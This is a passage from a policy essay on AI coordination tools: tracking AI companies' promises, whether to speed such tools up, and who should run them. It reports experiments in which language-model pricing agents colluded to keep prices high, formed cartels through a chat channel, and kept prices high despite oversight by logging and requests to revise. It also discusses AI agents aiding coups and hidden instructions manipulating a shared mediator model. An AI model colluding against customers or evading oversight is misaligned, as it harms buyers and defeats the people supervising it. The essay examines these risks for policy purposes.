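The second benefit is exposing broken promises. Jennifer Wang and colleagues (2025) did by hand what a track-record tool would automate, scoring 16 companies on the voluntary commitments they had made to the White House in 2023, using only what the companies had disclosed. The average score was 53 percent, and OpenAI scored highest with 83 percent. The average for protecting model weights, the files that would let a thief run a model, was 17 percent. AI could update such scores every week. For the White House accord of September 2026, it could also keep a weekly list of which companies had named an outside auditor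 and which had published the results.

But a low score may mean that a company broke its promise or merely that it said nothing in public. A company could also raise its score by publishing more without changing what it does. In July 2023 OpenAI promised 20 percent of the computing power it had secured so far to a team working on controlling superintelligence. The following May, *Fortune* reported, citing people who knew about the team's requests, that the team had never received anything close to that. A tool that read only public statements could not have found this. At most, it could have kept flagging that OpenAI never said how much the team was getting.

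Track records would depend on embedded evaluators, whistleblowers and journalists for their most important facts, and would make those facts easier to find and remember. If everyone saw the same record, a company's broken promise could also become common knowledge, which would make it harder for a government or a rival to pretend not to have noticed. This would not work if only one political side trusted the record. Bridging could help prevent that if the reviewers came from the companies as well as from their critics.

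The argument is weakest in assuming that exposure would change anything. Published audits reduced the vote for corrupt mayors in Brazil, but voters don't choose the heads of AI companies, and customers may care more about price and quality than about safety promises. Exposure would have to work through investors, recruits, regulators or legislators. Researchers could test the effect on legislators fairly cheaply by giving the staff of a randomly chosen group a regularly updated record of what each AI company had promised and done. They could then compare the questions those legislators asked at hearings, and the amendments they proposed, with those of their colleagues.

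## Should these tools be hurried along? Misuse, control and timing

AI forecasters and note-writers already work well, AI mediators have helped small groups, and confidential AI auditors are still mostly a proposal. Someone who thinks these tools are useful could still doubt that it is worth spending money and effort to get them sooner, because they may arrive soon enough anyway or because they would also help cartels and conspirators.

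### The case for speed

Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt expect that a deliberate push could bring the most obviously profitable AI applications forward by a few weeks or months, and those with weaker commercial incentives by many months or even years. They don't think anyone could bring an important application forward by decades, because companies tend to build valuable things soon after they become possible. Even a small gain could matter while AI is improving quickly, if it means a protective tool arrives before the danger it protects against.

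Suppose a verification tool is equally likely to arrive at any time from two years before the world needs it to two years after. Speeding it up by three months gets it there in time only if it would otherwise have been up to three months late, which has a 3 in 48 chance, or about 6 percent. For a one-year speedup, the chance is 25 percent. A three-month speedup is therefore unlikely to matter for any one tool, but a 6 percent chance that it makes inspections possible in time could easily justify paying a small team.

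Delaying the danger by three months would help as much as bringing the tool forward by the same amount. But a delay usually requires rivals to agree, while anyone can start building a tool. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt suggest collecting training data, writing tests that show whether a tool works, improving the software around existing models, and persuading AI companies to set aside computing power. The next generation of models may make that software obsolete, but a set of realistic company records with hidden violations could be used to test any future auditor.

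### Would a push change anything?

Companies are already building the profitable tools. Startups and frontier AI companies are competing to build better forecasting systems, and professional forecasters' lead over the best bots in Metaculus's comparison fell from 20 points to almost nothing in about a year. A charity that paid for one more forecasting bot would probably change little. Confidential monitoring between rival states is a better candidate for charitable funding, because it has few potential customers, needs a lot of money before it earns any, and mostly benefits people who will never pay for it.

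A push to build these tools might also speed up AI in general. Forethought replies that some applications, such as automated negotiation, seem peripheral to core AI progress. Only the net gain counts in the calculation above. If the work brings the tool forward by three months and the danger by one, the gain is two months. Software for monitoring treaties would hardly affect when the danger arrives. Forecasting is a less clear case, because a system that could predict which experiments will succeed would also help people build more capable AI.

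The main obstacle may be that people don't want to use these tools. American intelligence agencies ran a prediction market for ten years and then closed it, and Germans in one study were less willing to join a deliberation if AI ran it. Getting a tool three months earlier doesn't help if the parties won't use it. Trust takes time to build, which is a reason to start early on trials rather than on better models. Two AI companies could let the same auditor check a low-stakes promise, such as how long they keep users' data, before asking it to check a promise to pause AI development.

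Being able to build a tool without permission is an advantage only if the tool is a good idea. Suppose ten groups could each build a harmful tool, and each has an independent 10 percent chance of misjudging it as safe. The chance that at least one builds it is about 65 percent. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse. It matters little for a forecasting benchmark but a great deal for a tool that makes secret agreements enforceable. Groups working on riskier tools like this should consult one another, even though nobody requires them to.

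### Coordination against everyone else

In *Coordination, Good and Bad* (2020), Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, describes collusion as a group defecting against a larger group. Companies that compete on price are in a prisoner's dilemma, and their customers benefit because the companies can't escape it. A tool that lets two AI developers escape their own dilemma could also let two cement companies fix prices.

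Cartels have used confidential monitoring before. From 1993 a Swiss consulting firm, AC-Treuhand, worked for a group of chemical companies that were fixing prices and dividing up the market. It kept their agreement in its safe in Zurich, collected their sales figures and calculated which companies had deviated from their quotas. The European Commission fined the firm a symbolic €1,000 in 2003. An AI system could do this work more cheaply and without employees who might go to the police.

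Coup plotters have a similar problem, because they need many people and any of them may talk. If a plot needs 50 people and each has an independent 5 percent chance of exposing it, the plot has an 8 percent chance of staying secret. If AI agents replace 40 of them, the chance rises to 60 percent. Secure channels would have about the same effect if they reduced the chance of exposure to 1 percent for each of all 50 people. People can also refuse orders. In August 1991 a KGB special forces unit declined to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup against Gorbachev soon collapsed. AI agents might not refuse unless their developers had trained them to.

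But small groups already coordinate fairly easily, as Forethought points out. If AI makes coordination easy for everyone, it could help three million customers more than the three executives who can already meet in a hotel room. Enforcement agencies can use AI too. *AI and collusion* (2026), a post by Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), describes how the regulator uses AI to screen markets for collusion. The CMA also offers up to £250,000 to people who report cartels, but this incentive works only while some of the participants are human.

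### Algorithms that learn to keep prices high

Sellers can end up with something like a cartel even if none of them wanted one. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, simulated markets in which two competing sellers left their prices to a simple learning program. The program keeps a table of how valuable it expects each of 15 possible prices to be, given what both sellers charged in the previous round. After each round, it updates one entry in the table:

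new value = (1 − α) × old value + α × (profit this round + 0.95 × best value available next round).

The learning rate, α, is the weight the program gives to the latest result. At first the program picks prices at random, but it increasingly chooses those with the highest values. The two programs started with no information about the market and couldn't communicate.

Calvano and colleagues measured profits on a scale from 0 percent (ordinary competition) to 100 percent (monopoly). With two sellers, the pricing programs reached between 70 and 90 percent, depending on how they learned. In the setting the researchers studied most closely, the figure was 85 percent with two sellers, 64 with three and 56 with four.

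To find out why neither program undercut the other, the researchers forced one of them to lower its price. The other cut its price in response, and both usually returned to the old price within five to seven rounds. The forced cut typically reduced the first program's long-run profits by 3 to 4 percent, so undercutting was unprofitable. Programs with no memory of past prices couldn't punish a price cut, and they charged close to the competitive price as a result.

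The programs learned slowly. In one typical setting they took an average of 850,000 rounds to stabilize, or more than a year and a half at one price change a minute. Language models avoid this delay because their training data has already taught them about markets. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had OpenAI's GPT-4 set prices for two competing firms over 300 rounds. In each round, each firm's model received recent prices, its own sales and profits, and notes it had written earlier. Its instructions were to maximize long-run profit and didn't mention cooperating with the other firm.

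The competitive price in this market was 1.47, and a monopolist would have charged 1.92. When the models were told that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales, the average price was 1.69. When they were instead told again that profit was important, prices were higher, sometimes above the monopoly level. Some of the models' notes included the aim of avoiding price wars. To test whether such notes affected prices, the researchers rewound a simulation and gave a model notes advising against a price war, and it then charged substantially more.

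In February 2026 Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2, using the instructions that had produced the highest prices. The average price was 1.79, and the firms earned 43 percent of the extra profit a monopoly would have made. Profits had been closer to the monopoly level with GPT-4, but with GPT-5.2 they were still well above the competitive level.

High prices are less stable when the sellers differ. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, ran similar markets with the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1. "Patient" models had instructions to maximize profit over a long period:

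| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient models | 22% |
| One patient and one short-sighted model | 10% |
| One model with less data on its rival's past prices | 7% |
| One larger and one smaller model, both patient | 21% |
| Three patient models | 36% |
| Four patient models | 11% |
| Five patient models | 3% |

A difference in model size hardly mattered because the larger model led on price and the smaller one followed. Three sellers raised prices even more than two did, but took longer.

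Models collude more openly if they can talk to each other. *Emergent price fixing by LLM auction agents* describes a simulated auction with an optional chat channel. Models from every major developer used the channel to form cartels. One agent proposed that all sellers ask for 63 in the next round and that nobody undercut that price. The instructions didn't suggest colluding, but they told each agent that its only goal was profit, which may have made it less likely to consider the law.

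Supervision works better on some models than others. Anto and Vazquez, in *Oversight is Not Compliance*, tested three interventions: logging a model's prices, asking it to revise them once, and vetoing them. Vetoes brought Claude Sonnet 4's prices down to the competitive level. A request to revise pushed DeepSeek-Chat V3's prices below that level, while GPT-5.4 mini's prices stayed too high under all three interventions.

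These markets are all simulations, and there is little evidence from real ones. Keppo and colleagues cite a study of German gas stations in which pricing algorithms raised margins only where all local competitors had adopted them. The CMA says researchers have not reached a consensus.

The experiments are also encouraging, because the simple programs kept prices high by briefly punishing a price cut and then forgiving it, and two AI developers could sustain a slowdown in the same way. This would probably be harder for developers, who can hide their work and may get few chances to respond, whereas sellers see each other's prices immediately and compete for thousands of rounds. AI delegates that negotiate for companies every day are much more like these sellers. They could end up colluding at customers' expense without the companies ever asking them to.

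### Threats and permanent promises

Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt raise the possibility that sufficiently reliable AI systems could enforce parts of a treaty. In the slow-or-race dilemma, A and B could each hand control of their training runs to a system that lets either of them race only if the other does. Each would then get 4 instead of 2, without having to trust the other's intentions.

The same kind of system could enforce a threat. Suppose A says it will start a price war, which would cost A $10 million and B $50 million, unless B pays it $30 million. B can ignore this, because A would lose money by going ahead. But if A first hands the decision to a system that it can't switch off, B is better off paying. B's best defense is to commit to never paying before A has made its threat, so both have a reason to commit quickly. If each commits without knowing that the other has, the price war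 happens and they lose a total of $60 million.

A commitment tool could block any promise that the other party hasn't accepted in advance. This would allow a mutual slowdown but not a threat. Someone else could still build a tool without this restriction, which is a reason to be more cautious about publishing methods for binding commitments than methods for forecasting.

Even a promise that everyone accepts can turn out badly if nobody can change it. For example, a system that permanently enforced the training limits in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty would permit too much once training became more efficient. Other permanent agreements could prohibit too much, or divide power between two countries according to which was ahead in 2026.

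Ordinary treaties deal with this by letting countries leave. The 1987 missile treaty allowed either side to withdraw on six months' notice but required it to comply until then, which gave the other side time to prepare. An AI agreement could also expire every year unless the parties renewed it. Exit and expiry clauses weaken the commitment, but a pacing agreement only has to hold long enough for safety research to catch up, and the parties could extend it if they needed more time.

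### When every mediator makes the same mistake

If five mediators each have an independent 10 percent chance of misjudging a proposal, a majority of them will be wrong less than 1 percent of the time. If all five run on the same model and fail on the same cases, a majority will be wrong 10 percent of the time, so asking five is no more reliable than asking one.

Bias is harder to notice when every mediator shares it. A human mediator who favors large companies affects only a few cases, and the losing parties can compare their results with those of other mediators. A popular model with the same bias could skew thousands of agreements, and none of them would look unusual beside the others. A hidden instruction that manipulated the model once could also work everywhere else the model is used. The risk is greatest if one model acts as delegate, mediator and auditor in the same agreement, because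 a flaw in its goals would then affect the bargain, the wording and the inspection.

Shared models can also make collusion easier. *LLM Collusion* (Cao and Hu, 2026) analyzes how two sellers who rely on the same pre-trained model can end up colluding. Buying from different suppliers would help only if their models behaved differently. In Keppo and colleagues' markets, a larger and a smaller model kept prices about as high as two models of the same size. Fish and colleagues report that models in the Claude and Gemini series also tend to charge too much, though to varying degrees.

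Parties could measure how much different models' errors overlap by giving the models the same practice disputes and counting how often they make the same mistake. Parties could also run an older, simpler model alongside the main one and have people investigate when the two disagree. The older model would probably be worse at mediating but less able to deceive anyone.

### What "defense-favored" means

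Forethought uses the term "defense-favored" for the coordination tools it wants to encourage. It considers speeding up all coordination technology risky, and supports projects that watch for harm and choose designs with little potential for misuse. One defense-favored tool is open facilitation, in which an AI helps a group reach a decision and everyone can see how. The other is "charter tech", which would study a constitution, company charter or treaty and predict how people might exploit it. Charter tech is safe only if many people have access to it, since someone planning a takeover could otherwise use it to find weak points before anyone else had fixed them.

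Forethought also wants AI to help oversight bodies compare what an institution says in public with its internal records. It gives the example of the British Post Office, which prosecuted hundreds of branch managers over false losses reported by its own faulty software. An AI with access to the internal error reports might have found the contradiction years earlier. But most institutions would resist giving an AI that access, so securing it might require new laws.

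The strongest candidates for "defense-favored" tools, such as open facilitation, would do little to slow an AI race because developers can't use them to check whether a rival is secretly training a model. Confidential monitoring could reveal this, and it is what rival developers need most, but Forethought considers it among the tools most open to abuse.

Forethought isn't sure which designs are best, whether the resulting shifts in power would be good overall, or how a tool that introduces people with shared interests could protect their privacy without hiding criminals. It argues that careful people should start early because someone will build these tools anyway. But if that's true, a push is less likely to gain much time. Early work could still be valuable if it set standards that later companies copied, such as keeping a record that a court could open.

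### Who should run the tools?

A reader of Forethought's newsletter asks who would control the "coordination layer" and compares it to owning the infrastructure through which money moves. Joint ownership of such infrastructure protects users from one another, but not from the government where the system is located. SWIFT, the network that carries payment messages between banks, is a cooperative owned by its users. But it is based in Belgium, so it had to obey when the European Union ordered it to cut off Iranian banks in 2012 and several Russian banks in 2022.

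A frontier AI company would be a poor choice to run a neutral tool for its rivals, because it could read their secrets, change the model halfway through a negotiation or withdraw it. Karpf's objection to letting AI companies set the pace also applies here. He argues that all of Amodei's proposals benefit Anthropic and that the company could revise them whenever they got in its way. He also expects independent evaluators to drift toward the industry, since someone who works beside Anthropic's employees for a fifth of their pay will eventually apply for a job there. He compares the arrangement to Enron's relationship with Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved its fraudulent accounts.

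Critics on the right share the suspicion. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon*, a 2026 opinion piece, warns that leading AI companies could use safety concerns to shape rules that keep competitors out. It compares this to drug companies designing an approval process too expensive for any generic drug maker. A company that ran the standard verification tool could do something similar by writing tests that its own models passed easily.

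Karpf wants governments to enforce the rules, which makes sense for companies in one country. But a foreign rival has good reasons to distrust a government's tool. From 1970, American and West German intelligence secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold encryption machines to more than 100 countries. In 2020 the *Washington Post* reported that American spies had monitored Anwar Sadat's messages to Cairo while President Carter was mediating the Camp David talks. A Chinese developer would also remember that the US government took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days in June 2026. Any mediator that relied on those models would have stopped working, even in the middle of negotiations.

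Publishing how a tool works would remove some of these doubts, since both sides could approve one version and check that nobody had changed it. But reading the tool's instructions isn't enough, because in Fish and colleagues' experiment a few harmless-looking words in the instructions substantially changed the prices. The parties would also have to test how the tool behaves, and keep some test cases secret so that its makers couldn't prepare for them.

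Competition between providers would make each easier to replace. But if the parties choose and pay their own providers, the most lenient one may win the most business. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid credit-rating agencies to rate their securities, and the agencies gave top ratings to many securities that later failed. As with embedded evaluators, a common fund could assign providers instead, as long as the parties could reject one with an obvious conflict of interest.

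A public auditor could test the providers with invented cases and publish their error rates. It could also require companies to register with the competition authority any agreement they made through such a tool, even if the details stayed secret. This would deter ordinary cartels, which have to hide their existence from the authority, but not companies whose pacing agreement had government approval. Registration wouldn't show that an agreement was good for outsiders, though, since OPEC, the group of oil-exporting countries, publicly announces production limits that can raise prices for oil buyers.

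All these safeguards take time, which conflicts with the case for speed. A single company could probably launch a mediator within months, while rivals might need a year to agree on who should own one. But a mediator that rivals refuse to use doesn't protect them, however early it arrives. For tools that work only if rivals use them together, it is therefore most useful to speed up the agreement on who will run them, and developers can start on that before the software is ready.
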